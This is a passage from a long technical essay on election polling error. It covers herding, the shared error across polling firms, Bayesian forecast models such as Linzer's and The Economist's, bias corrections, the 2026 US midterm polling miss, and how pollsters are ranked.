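and settled on a value of 0.5. For a party at 40% in polls of 1,500 and 2,000 people, the difference between the polls then has a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 1.7. Together the two polls are worth about 2,340 independent interviews, not 3,500.

Weighting by past vote can produce scatter this small without any firm looking at another's results, so the small scatter does not prove herding. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found no evidence of herding in the 2024 American polls, despite their close agreement, and concluded that wider use of political variables in sampling and weighting had probably reduced the spread.

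### Agreement without accuracy

Herding makes a polling average look more precise while making it less accurate. Suppose ten firms publish one after another, and the noise in each firm's own result has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the firms work independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.63 points. If instead each firm after the first publishes a figure halfway between its own result and the average of the polls already out, the published figures scatter by about 1 point, but the standard deviation of their average rises to 0.84 because the first few polls influence all the later ones. A reader who estimated the average's standard deviation from that scatter would get 0.33.

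Firms can produce the same appearance by withholding results. In Australia in 2019, according to Inside Story, one pollster withheld a poll for fear of being the one to get the election wrong. Mark the Ballot (2025) again found suspiciously close agreement among polls in 2025, but only in the two-party-preferred figures. The same firms' figures for the major parties' own vote shares varied by a normal amount. Because firms' reputations depend mainly on the two-party figure, this pattern is better evidence of herding than a small spread alone. The average can still turn out to be right even if firms herd.

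Polling firms can share an error without herding. In the final German polls of 2017, all eight firms put the Christian Democratic alliance between 34 and 37%, but it won 32.9%. The firms' average was 3 points too high, while their figures had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Four years later, the same eight firms' average for the alliance was 1.7 points too low.

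## Forecasting models that set the size of the common error in advance, 2020 to 2026

Analysts can calculate the common election error only after the count, so a forecaster has to assume beforehand how large it might be. Polls from the current campaign show how far each firm leans relative to the others, how much the polls scatter, and how they have moved since the spring. But they measure only the sum of support and common error. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *The Economist*'s model of US presidential elections.

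The forecaster therefore takes σ_c, the standard deviation of the common error, from past elections and puts it into the prior.

### From a polling average to a chance of winning

With a flat prior on the result and one poll from each of n firms on the eve of a two-party race, a party's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar y - 50}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + (\sigma_h^2+\sigma^2)/n}}\right)$$

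where ȳ is the average of the polls in per cent and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose 20 firms put the party at 51.5% on average. With the standard deviations from the Spanish worked example (2 points for the common error, 1 for house effects and 2 for noise), the average has a total standard deviation of 2.06 points. The party is 0.73 standard deviations above 50%, so its chance of winning is about 77%. A forecaster who counted only independent noise would use a standard deviation of 0.45 points, which would put the party 3.4 standard deviations above 50% and its chance of winning at over 99.9%.

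| Common error, σ_c (points) | Total standard deviation | Polls at 50.5% | Polls at 51.5% | Polls at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, noise only | 0.45 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 67% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 60% | 77% | 93% |
| 3 | 3.04 | 57% | 69% | 84% |

The polls are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the forecaster's assumptions.

The standard deviation of the common error, σ_c, is uncertain. If the estimate of 2 points came from five past elections, replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed t distribution lowers a candidate's chance of winning from 77% to 75% with polls at 51.5%, and from 93% to 90% with polls at 53%.

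### Linzer's model without house effects

Linzer (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, showed how to forecast every US state on every day of a campaign, including days and states without polls. For state s on day t, the Democrat's expected share in the polls is

$$\text{logit}(p_{s,t}) = \beta_{s,t} + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_T = 0, \qquad \beta_{s,T} \sim N(\text{logit}(f_s),\ s_f^2)$$

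β belongs to the state, and δ is a national swing that moves all states together. Both follow random walks that start on election day, T, and run backwards into the campaign. The starting point for each state is f_s, a forecast made without current horse-race polls. Linzer based it on the "fundamentals", which here means economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long the president's party has held office. He set the standard deviation s_f to 0.32 early in the campaign and 0.22 for the last ten weeks. In an even race those values are about 8 and 6 points of vote share, so the polls soon outweigh the fundamentals.

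The national swing fills gaps in the data. Indiana had only six polls between May and August 2008, so its estimated trend for those months comes largely from the other 49 states.

Linzer left out house effects because most firms had too few polls. More than 150 organisations published the 1,731 state polls of 2008, and the median organisation published two. He also expected house effects to cancel out in an average. He could also have allowed for the extra error by treating every sample as smaller than it was, but he rejected this because the model would then underestimate how much opinion moves, making its forecasts even more overconfident.

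Having few polls per firm is a weaker reason not to estimate firms' leans than it seems, because partial pooling is designed to handle firms with only two polls and would keep their estimated leans close to zero. The seven busiest firms conducted 64% of the polls, enough to estimate their relative leans well.

The lack of a common error affects the forecast more. Because δ is zero on election day, the model treats the final polls in a state as random samples of the actual vote. Its election-day forecasts in 2008 missed the state results by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the fundamentals alone, and picked the wrong winner only in Indiana. But its 90% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the results, which Linzer attributes mainly to safe states with few polls.

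Florida had 113 polls, and its final 90% interval for Barack Obama ran from 50.1 to 51.9%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 points and a 97% chance of winning the state. The state presidential races that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied suggest a common error of about 1.5 points. Adding that error would widen the interval to between 48.4 and 53.6% and lower Obama's chance to 73%. He won 51.4%, which was within the original, narrower interval.

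### The terms of *The Economist*'s model

Merlin Heidemanns, Andrew Gelman and G. Elliott Morris extended Linzer's approach for *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 presidential election. Their model adds the terms that Linzer left out. With slightly simplified notation, the expected share in a state poll is

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \theta_{s,t} + c_s + h_j + m_k + r_l + a_j u_t + \varepsilon_i$$

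where θ is latent support in log-odds. For a national poll, the model replaces θ + c with an average over the states, weighted by their expected shares of the national vote. Sampling error comes on top of these terms.

| Term | Prior | What the current polls can show |
|---|---|---|
| House effect, h | Normal around zero | Differences between firms |
| Interview mode, m | Normal around zero | Differences between, say, telephone and online polls |
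| Population polled, r | Normal around zero | Differences between polls of likely voters, registered voters and adults |
| Partisan non-response, u | Drifts from day to day but tends back to zero | Changes in the gap between two groups of firms |
| State polling error, c | Normal around zero, correlated across states | Only its sum with support |
| Latent support, θ | Random walk backwards from a fundamentals forecast | Movement between polls, but not after the last one |
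| Other noise, ε | Normal, with separate spreads for state and national polls | Scatter that the other terms leave over |

The non-response term accounts for temporary swings in people's willingness to answer polls, which a random walk alone would treat as changes of opinion. The model applies the term to only one group of firms, defined by how they weight their samples (a_j is 1 for that group and 0 for the rest). If the two groups' polls move apart for two weeks and then come back together, the model can attribute the gap to non-response instead of a change in support. The model would still treat a swing in response that affected both groups equally as a change of opinion.

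The 2024 version replaced this term with one for partisan sponsors. It adds an amount η to polls with Democratic sponsors and subtracts the same amount from polls with Republican sponsors. The prior allows only positive values of η, which builds in the assumption that sponsored polls favour their sponsors. Comparisons with independent polls can update the estimate of η.

The forecasters choose the spreads of these priors in advance. Han and colleagues use symbols for the spreads of the house, mode and population effects and give no values. Their test shift of 0.75 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point, implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the state polling errors, slightly below the 1.5 points suggested by the state races of 2000 to 2012. The average miss of 2.4 points that Bon and colleagues found for election day in 2016 would be nearly twice that 1.3-point standard deviation.

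The mode and population effects also make the common error larger than c alone implies, because their priors don't force them to average zero. If firms use three modes equally often, the average mode effect has a variance of σ_m²/3. If the mode and population effects each had a standard deviation of 1 point and three categories, they would raise a common error of 1.3 points to an effective 1.5. House effects with the same standard deviation would add much less, because the average of 20 firms' house effects has a variance of only σ_h²/20.

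### How the fundamentals help to judge the polls

Polls alone cannot update the common error, but polls and fundamentals together can. If the fundamentals point to a vote share of f with a standard deviation of s_f points, a gap between the polls and f is partly evidence that the polls are wrong. Ignoring trends, the best estimate of the common error is

$$\hat c = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + s_f^2 + (\sigma_h^2+\sigma^2)/n}\,(\bar y - f)$$

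If the fundamentals predict 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points in the earlier example of 20 firms at 51.5%, the estimated common error is 0.5 points, and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.7. The forecast becomes 51.0%, and the chance of winning falls from 77% to 73%.

This update's reliability depends on the two spreads behind it. Linzer's fundamentals forecast used 15 past elections, so its error is also hard to estimate. For most of the 2016 campaign, the fundamentals in *The Economist*'s model implied a close race, while the polls had Hillary Clinton well ahead. The model's priors for the fundamentals and the polling error determined how much of her lead it treated as real, and neither prior could be tested with the polls.

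### Dropping terms and predicting the next polls

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, compared eight forecasting models on the 2016 polls. One was the full model and one used only the fundamentals. Three versions removed bias terms or the fundamentals:

- no fundamentals;
- no mode, population or non-response effects;
- none of those effects and no house effects either.

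Another version estimated the states without pooling information between them. Of the last two, one changed how the trend moved from day to day and the other added a stock market index.

Yao and colleagues fitted each version every week to the polls published so far and recorded how much probability it gave to the next week's polls. They then combined the versions, using weights that could differ between states but shrank toward a national average. The combination predicted the polls better than using whichever single version had recently done best. Its advantage was largest early in the year. As polls accumulated, the versions improved and their predictions became more alike, partly because some differed only in their priors.

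The comparison mainly tested ways to combine models and does not rank the terms by importance. It also cannot test the common error, because the score depends on future polls, not the election result. A version that was badly wrong about the result could therefore score as well as one that was right.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Another way to learn what a term contributes is to change its prior and see how the forecast moves. Refitting a model with more than 14,000 unknowns for every change is slow. Han and colleagues instead start with 1,000 draws from the original posterior and give each draw the weight

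$$w \propto \frac{\text{probability under the new assumption}}{\text{probability under the old assumption}}$$

They make the change in 30 small steps. When a few draws begin to dominate the weighted average, they resample the draws and refresh them with a short simulation. For nearly all the unknowns, the results closely matched those of a full refit.

When Han and colleagues tested a nonzero mean for the polling error, the 2016 forecasts moved substantially. They appeared to change less in states where the fundamentals favoured the Democrats than in states where they favoured the Republicans, which Han and colleagues interpret as an unintended partisan asymmetry. Some of the difference may arise because they report relative changes in the Democratic share. A drop of 1 point is 2.5% of a 40% share but 1.7% of a 60% share, so even a uniform shift would look smaller in Democratic states.

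They also varied the weight that the model's correlations give to similarity between states rather than to uniform movement. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.99 widened the forecast of electoral votes and fattened its tails, while lowering it to 0.51 narrowed the forecast. A likely explanation is that the many polls measure uniform movement precisely, so giving it more weight leaves less uncertainty in the forecast, even though states that move together can all be lost together.

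The same change, which made it harder for all states to move together, also led the model to attribute more of the gap between polls and fundamentals to mode and population effects. These effects have few categories, so a modest change in each can shift every poll at once. Shifting them all through house effects would require similar changes for dozens of firms, which the prior on house effects makes very unlikely. An estimated "telephone effect" may therefore partly reflect a disagreement between polls and fundamentals that is unrelated to telephone polling.

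Han and colleagues added an invented poll of 800 respondents to each state in turn, 60 days before the election. Each poll was 5 points away from the state's forecast, nearly three times the standard error of a random sample that size. The poll moved the forecast most in states with strong correlations to other states, and it also moved the forecasts in those other states. They regard this spillover as a weakness, because one odd poll can shift much of the map. But spillover also allowed Linzer to follow Indiana with six polls. Whether it helps depends on whether the assumed correlations are right.

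### What more polling could have shown in Wisconsin

Cademartori (2026), in *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty*, asked which missing information would have made the 2016 forecast for Wisconsin more precise. The 95% interval for Clinton's share ran from 47.8 to 56.4%, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. For any unknown quantity x, the method estimates

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{E[\text{Var}(\theta \mid \text{polls}, x)]}{\text{Var}(\theta \mid \text{polls})}}$$

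This is roughly the fraction of the standard deviation that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned x. A value of 1 means x would not help.

Cademartori simulated 18 polls of Wisconsin dated one week before the election, after the last real polls in the data. All came from the firm that had polled the state most often, but they used different combinations of interview mode, population and adjustment for non-response. The next table gives the results, converted to percentage points. The middle two rows are approximate because they come from rounded comparisons with the other rows.

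| What the forecaster learns | Fraction of the standard deviation left | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 2.2 |
| 18 more polls | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 18 more polls and the state polling errors | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 18 more polls and all the bias terms | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| True support in every state, six days before the vote | 0.33 | 0.7 |

The 18 polls alone would have reduced the uncertainty by only about a tenth. When Cademartori added individual bias terms to the polls, only the state polling error made a substantial difference. One firm took all 18 polls, but knowing its house effect exactly would have helped little, probably because its many earlier polls had already shown how it differed from other firms.

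The last row shows the uncertainty about late changes of opinion. A standard deviation of 0.7 points over six days corresponds to a drift of about 0.3 points a day. Cademartori describes the 0.7 points as at least a third of the total uncertainty, which is true of the standard deviation, but late changes account for only about a ninth of the variance. They therefore added much less uncertainty than the polls' possible errors.

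These fractions describe the model's own uncertainty, so they depend on its priors. With a larger σ_c, the polling error would account for more of the total and extra polls would help even less. The estimates also tend to understate how much each piece of information would help, because they rely on an imperfect prediction of θ from x.

Han and colleagues recommend two ways to learn more about the polling error. The first is to use information from outside the polls, such as detailed data on the make-up of each state's electorate. The second is to link the polling errors of successive elections instead of treating each one as an independent draw from a distribution centered on zero.

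## Whether the common error has a predictable direction: US elections, 2016 to 2026

A forecaster who sets the spread of the common error in advance must also decide whether to set its mean to zero or to assume that the polls will miss in the same direction as in recent elections.

In late October 2026, assuming a direction for the shared polling error could change which party a model forecast to control the US Senate. *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) reported polling averages that would give Democrats 54 of the 100 seats. Six of their seven leads in Republican-held seats were under 4 points. If the polls had overstated Democrats' margins by 4 points everywhere, Democrats would have lost those six and won 48 seats at most. The polls instead understated Democrats, who finished with 56 seats.

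### The record since 2016

The next table gives the errors in points of margin. A plus sign means the polls overstated Democrats, and a minus sign means they understated them.

| Election | Error | Polls compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about +3 | Presidential |
| 2018 | minus, smaller than 4 | Senate |
| 2020 | about +4 | Presidential, by state |
| 2022 | minus, smaller than 4 | Senate |
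| 2024 | about +3 | Presidential |
| 2026 | about −5 | National House vote |
| 2026 | −3.5 | House vote and individual races |

The figures for 2016 and 2024 come from Marc Novicoff of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026). National tracking polls were close to the result on average in 2016, so that year's 3-point figure probably reflects state polls. Morris and Marriner give the direction of the 2018 and 2022 errors but not their size. The upper limit of 4 points for those two years comes from a Pew Research Center review, which found that the 2026 error was about 4 points and larger than in either of those midterms.

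The 2026 error grew as the count went on. The day after the election, Democrats led the national House vote by about 12 points. By 13 November, Morris expected a final margin of about 14 points, compared with 9 in the late polls. The Pew review found that Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 contests for senator or governor (*Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins*, 2026). One exception was Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, whose lead the polls overstated by less than 3 points. In the updated version, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) singles out Texas and Georgia for especially large misses. In the Texas governor's race, the polls had the Republican ahead by 2.3 points, but the Democrat won by 7.1 (Stevenson, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

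Whether the polls missed by more in 2026 than in 2016 depends on the measure. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) uses the national House vote. Morris averages over many races and ranks the 2026 miss fourth largest since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The typical miss over that period is 2.8 points, so the 2026 miss of 3.5 points is bad but not extraordinary.

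The direction of the polling error in 2018 and 2022 is less certain than the table suggests. Morris describes 2026 as the first year since 2012 in which polls understated Democrats overall. Chen and colleagues found moderate but consistent errors against Republican Senate candidates from 2014 to 2020, and no such pattern in 2022. The studies cover different offices and different parts of the campaign. An average error close to zero in both midterms would explain why its direction depends on which polls the analyst includes.

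Polls can be inaccurate even when their errors average near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Debrief · 2024 cycle*, from the poll-scoring website PoliAgg, puts the average absolute error at 4.5 points in 2018, 4.6 in 2022 and 4.1 in 2024. In 2024 the polls overstated Democrats by 3.2 points on average, so most of that year's error was in one direction. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, more of the errors seem to have cancelled out.

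### Correcting the polls with past errors

If supporters of Donald Trump refuse surveys more often in every election, a forecaster can measure the shortage once and correct for it next time. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tested this with the 60,000 respondents of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The method uses an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

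$$\bar y - v = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\,\sqrt{v(1-v)}$$

Here ȳ is a candidate's share in the sample, v is the result and f is the fraction of the electorate in the sample. ρ is the correlation, across all voters, between being in the sample and supporting the candidate. Random sampling makes ρ zero on average.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large electorate. Pennsylvania had 2,503 respondents and 7.0 million voters, so the first square root is 53. The average correlation for Trump among all respondents was −0.0044, which implies a share about 12 points too low in an even race. In Texas, 4,222 interviews were no more informative than a random sample of 19 people.

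Chooi then estimated Trump's 2024 vote in each state using the average correlation from the 2016 survey and the 2016 turnout rates. The typical error fell from 13 points of vote share to 5. Among respondents confirmed as voters, the correlation was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's analysis of 2016, so Trump voters were still underrepresented, but less than in 2016.

This is good evidence that one survey's raw samples had the same problem eight years apart, but much weaker evidence for correcting published polls. Chooi used unweighted samples because the survey's final weights already take account of the 2024 result, whereas polling firms weight their samples before publishing. The corrected survey was also still less accurate than PoliAgg, whose error of 4.1 points of margin is equivalent to about 2 points of share. Chance explains part of that difference in small states such as Wyoming,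 which had 88 respondents. Finally, a single survey can't show how much of its bias is its own house effect and how much other firms share.

A second test used published polls. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data*, fitted a multilevel model to final-week state polls from 2016 and 2020. For candidate k in state s and a poll by firm j, it is

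$$\log y_{sjk} - \log v_{sk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_k + a_{sk} + u_j + \varepsilon_{sjk}$$

R_k is 1 for the Republican and 0 for the Democrat, a_sk is a state effect and u_j is a firm effect. The estimate of β₁ is −0.086, which means that in an even race the polls overstated the Democrat's margin by about 4 points.

After subtracting the estimated errors from the 2024 polls, the model picked the right winner in all 44 states with polls. A simple average was right in 41 but wrongly had Kamala Harris winning Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The model's advantage comes from these three close contests, where a shift of a few points toward Trump was enough to change the predicted winner.

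The firm effect in this model has the same value for both candidates, so it cancels out of the gap between them. Unlike the usual house effect, it can't represent a firm that leans toward a party, though it can represent one that leaves many respondents undecided. The cancellation may be why a version of the model without firm effects picked the same winners.

The model also has no term for the election year. It treats the 2016 and 2020 polls as repeated measurements of one fixed bias and gives β₁ a standard error of 0.020, or about 1 point of margin. If common errors have a standard deviation of 4 points of margin, the average common error over two elections has a standard error of 2.8 points.

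### When a correction makes the forecast worse

In 2026, the same 4-point correction would have cut the Democrats' lead from 9 points to about 5 and increased the error from 5 points to 9.

A correction can fail like this even when the polls do have a lasting bias. Suppose the common error has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ_c, and a forecaster subtracts the average error of the last E elections. That removes μ but adds the error in estimating it, so the correction reduces the expected squared error only if

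$$|\mu| > \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{E}}$$

With σ_c at 4 points of margin and three elections, the lasting bias has to exceed 2.3 points. The errors of 2016, 2020 and 2024 average 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the forecaster can't tell whether the true mean is above that threshold.

Partial pooling allows a smaller correction. If μ has a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate is

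$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_e c_e}{E + \sigma_c^2/2^2}$$

The three Trump elections give a shrunken correction of 10/7, or 1.4 points. Including 2018 and 2022 with errors of zero lowers it to 1.1. Adding only the 2026 House error to the three Trump elections lowers it to 0.6. Using the first correction would still have made the 2026 forecast worse, but by 1.4 points instead of 4.

A forecaster could also let the correction depend on whether the election is a presidential or a midterm one. Going by the directions that Morris and Marriner give, the polls overstated Democrats in all three presidential years and understated them in all three midterms. If each direction were a coin toss, a split this clean would have a 1 in 32 chance of occurring, and people looking for patterns could have found others. The pattern also fails in the two elections before 2016, since the polls understated Democrats in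 the presidential year of 2012 and overstated them in the 2014 midterms.

Trump's presence on the ballot fits the earlier years better, and it is a plausible cause because some of his supporters vote only when he is running and may distrust pollsters. But the evidence comes from three elections with the same candidate, who can't run again in 2028.

Pollsters also change their methods after they miss. Rothschild cites a Pew analysis that found that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party affiliation or past vote. If firms have already removed an old bias of 3 points, a forecaster who subtracts 3 points introduces an equal bias in the opposite direction. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe the search for the causes of polling error as aiming at a moving target.

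Recent evidence also weighed against the correction. Polls had understated Democratic support in the November 2025 elections in New Jersey and Virginia, as Draeger (2025) pointed out the next day in *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*. In 2026, a forecaster who wanted to follow the latest misses would have had to choose between these two state elections and the 2024 national election.

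### Features of an election that go with bias

If the direction of the error depends on the candidates or the state, a forecaster might predict it from those instead of from the previous miss. Chen and colleagues tested this with 9,298 polls of 367 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022. They started from the model that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used and let the mean of the common error depend on a feature x of the race:

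$$c_e \sim N(\mu_c + \beta x_e,\ \sigma_c^2)$$

They did the same for the excess variance. Each model included only one kind of feature, because the data were too sparse to support many at once.

| Feature | Association with the polls' error |
|---|---|
| Front-runner or incumbent | Overstated until 2004, no clear pattern afterwards |
| Larger Republican lead in the last poll | Republican overstated more |
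| Woman or minority candidate | Little sign that polls overstated them |
| More conservative Republican | Slightly understated |
| Republican control of the state | Republicans understated since 2014, but not before |
| Lower score on an index of state democracy | Republicans understated slightly more |
| Higher turnout or campaign spending | Less excess variance |
| Candidates further apart ideologically | Less excess variance |

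Chen and colleagues call these results relatively weak, and most of the variation in the errors remains unexplained. Some groups are small; only nine races had a Republican minority candidate against a white Democrat.

The result for leads in the last poll would appear even if front-runners had no special advantage in polls, because a poll that overstates a candidate by chance also shows that candidate with a larger lead. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for true margins across states and 5 points for polling errors. A candidate who is 10 points ahead in the poll will then be overstated by 0.6 points on average. Chen and colleagues suggest a bandwagon effect, in which supporters of the leading candidate are more eager to answer polls, but a lead measured with the same polls can't establish that.

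They link the results for state control and democracy to voter suppression. If some Democrats intend to vote but face obstacles at the polling place, even accurate polls will overstate their party's vote. The timing suggests another explanation, since polls understated Republicans nationally in most elections after 2014, and Republican-controlled states have more of the voters the polls were missing. In 2026 some of the largest underestimates of Democrats came from Texas and Georgia, both under Republican control. A forecaster who used state control to predict the error would have adjusted those polls the wrong way.

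### Why the polls understated Democrats in 2026

Morris attributes most of the miss to likely-voter models, while other analysts blame weighting by recalled vote or differences in who answered. The first two explanations are hard to separate because both imply that the final samples contained too many people who had voted for Trump in 2024.

The published figures suggest that they did. Nuttycombe and Foley's *Total Recall Bias*, an analysis by the election group State Navigate, found that the 2024 vote respondents recalled in the average poll since September was 2.2 points more Democratic than the real result. Trump won the two-party vote by 1.5 points, so this corresponds to a sample that had favoured Harris by 0.7 points. The Voter Poll, a survey of voters that Morris cites, found that the people who voted in 2026 had favoured her by about 5 points.

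That gap is large enough to explain most of the miss. Harris's voters backed Democrats for the House by 95 points, and Trump's voters backed Republicans by 84. Replacing Trump voters with Harris voters in 1% of the sample raises the Democratic lead by 1.8 points. Closing the 4.3-point gap in recalled margin requires replacing about 2.2% of the sample, which adds nearly 4 points to the lead. This is a rough estimate, because only about half of the polls published the recalled vote and people do not always report it truthfully.

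A likely-voter model could produce such a sample by relying too much on who had voted before. Morris found that the models relying most heavily on past voting seemed to be the most wrong. People who had skipped the 2024 election favoured Democrats by 46 points. If they made up 8% of voters in 2026, a model that excluded them all would have reduced a 14-point Democratic lead to 11 points. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, had warned before the vote that turnout is especially hard to predict in midterms.

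Morris's own poll supports this explanation. It weighted all adults to the 2024 result, but those who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris by 5.2 points, almost exactly as the actual voters had. The final published poll put Democrats 12 points ahead, closer to the result than the average of 9.

Nuttycombe and Foley argue that weighting by recalled vote introduces its own error. Some people who voted for Trump and now disapprove of him say that they didn't vote or that they chose a minor candidate. If a firm weights the people who still report voting for Trump up to his actual 2024 share, it counts his loyal supporters too heavily.

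For example, suppose a perfect sample contains 500 Harris voters and 500 Trump voters, but 20 of the Trump voters now say they didn't vote. Those 20 favour Democrats by 48 points, and the other groups vote as they did in 2026. The Democrats lead by 8.1 points in this sample. If the firm weights the 480 who say they voted for Trump up to 500 and keeps the other 20 as non-voters, the lead falls to 6.3 points.

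Nuttycombe and Foley estimated a loss of 1 to 2 points for Democrats in a typical House poll. They made this argument before the election, so they did not tailor it to the result, but the effect is too small to explain a 5-point miss alone. In their example from Virginia in 2025, the average poll's recalled vote was in line with the state's 2024 result, but the actual electorate had favoured Harris by about 6 points more. Morris's poll also used recalled vote, so weighting all adults this way can't be the main problem in every poll. Applying the 2024 result to a sample of likely midterm voters is a more serious mistake because it assumes that both candidates' supporters will turn out at the same rate.

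The evidence for non-response as a direct cause is the weakest. It would require Democrats to have answered polls less often than Republicans, but Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely both to take surveys and to vote. Their higher response rate could still have caused an error indirectly. If enthusiasm makes people both answer polls and vote, a firm that treats the extra Democrats purely as a sampling fault will remove some real information about turnout when it weights its sample.

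Matching respondents to official turnout records should help settle which explanation is right. If the polls had the right mix of voters before the firms applied their likely-voter models, the records will show that the models excluded people who voted. In its first review, Pew thought it was too early to choose between the explanations.

### Ranking firms by one election

After a large common error, the firms closest to the result are often those whose house effects happened to offset it. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five firms by average absolute error in six close Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll had the smallest error, at 2.1 points, followed by AtlasIntel (2.4), YouGov (4.0), InsiderAdvantage (4.9) and Emerson (7.2).

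The firms did not all poll the same races, which affects their ranking. Times/Siena, AtlasIntel and YouGov all missed by at least 5 points in Texas, but InsiderAdvantage's score doesn't include that state. Without Texas, YouGov's average error falls from 4.0 points to 3.0.

The table gives errors in the Democratic margin for the four firms that can be compared in Iowa, Kansas and Ohio, using the same sign convention as before. The Times/Siena poll was within 0.6 points in Ohio, but Stevenson doesn't give the direction, so the table counts that error as zero.

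| | Iowa | Kansas | Ohio | Average | Relative to the four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtlasIntel | −0.1 | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.3 | +3.5 |
| Times/Siena | −3.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| YouGov | −3.2 | −4.4 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| InsiderAdvantage | −5.7 | −6.5 | −3.2 | −5.1 | −3.0 |
| Average | −3.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.2 | 0 |

The last column estimates the relative house effects. If they had been the same in an election where the polls overstated Democrats by 3 points, as in 2024, InsiderAdvantage's average error would have been zero, YouGov's 1.6 points, Times/Siena's 3.9 and AtlasIntel's 6.5. The firms' ranking by accuracy would have reversed even if none had changed its methods.

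Three races are too few to measure most of these differences well. Sampling error alone gives the gap between AtlasIntel and Times/Siena a standard error of about 2.6 points, as large as the gap itself. The 6.5-point gap between AtlasIntel and InsiderAdvantage is about three standard errors, so it is probably more than sampling error. But InsiderAdvantage polled Kansas and Iowa one to three weeks earlier, so some of the gap may be a late change of opinion.

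The evidence of AtlasIntel's skill is stronger than one good ranking, because Rothschild reports that it also stood out for accuracy in 2024. Its final national poll in 2026 had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. AtlasIntel itself produced the ranking of national polls that put it first, but its poll was also very close to the 14-point margin Morris expected.

A constant house effect can't explain both successes. Other polls overstated Democrats by about 3 points in 2024, so AtlasIntel had to be about 3 points more Republican than the rest to be right. In 2026 it was 5 points more Democratic. A model with one lasting house effect per firm would average these to a Democratic lean of about 1 point. A reader who corrected the 2026 poll for the firm's apparent Republican lean in 2024 would have raised the Democratic lead from 14 points to 17.

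AtlasIntel's methods may avoid errors that other firms share, or the firm may have been lucky twice. If accuracy were pure luck, a firm would have a 1 in 100 chance of finishing in the top tenth in two consecutive elections. PoliAgg counted 86 firms in 2024, so we would expect about one to do this by luck.

AtlasIntel's state polls in 2026 were less accurate than its national poll. They overstated Democrats by 2.9 points in Maine and understated them by 6.2 in Texas. *The tortured pollsters department* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the firm's North Carolina poll had the Democrat, Roy Cooper, ahead by 15 points, and he won by 19.5. That poll was the most favourable to Cooper and still too low, but Garcia had dismissed it before the election because of AtlasIntel's uneven record.
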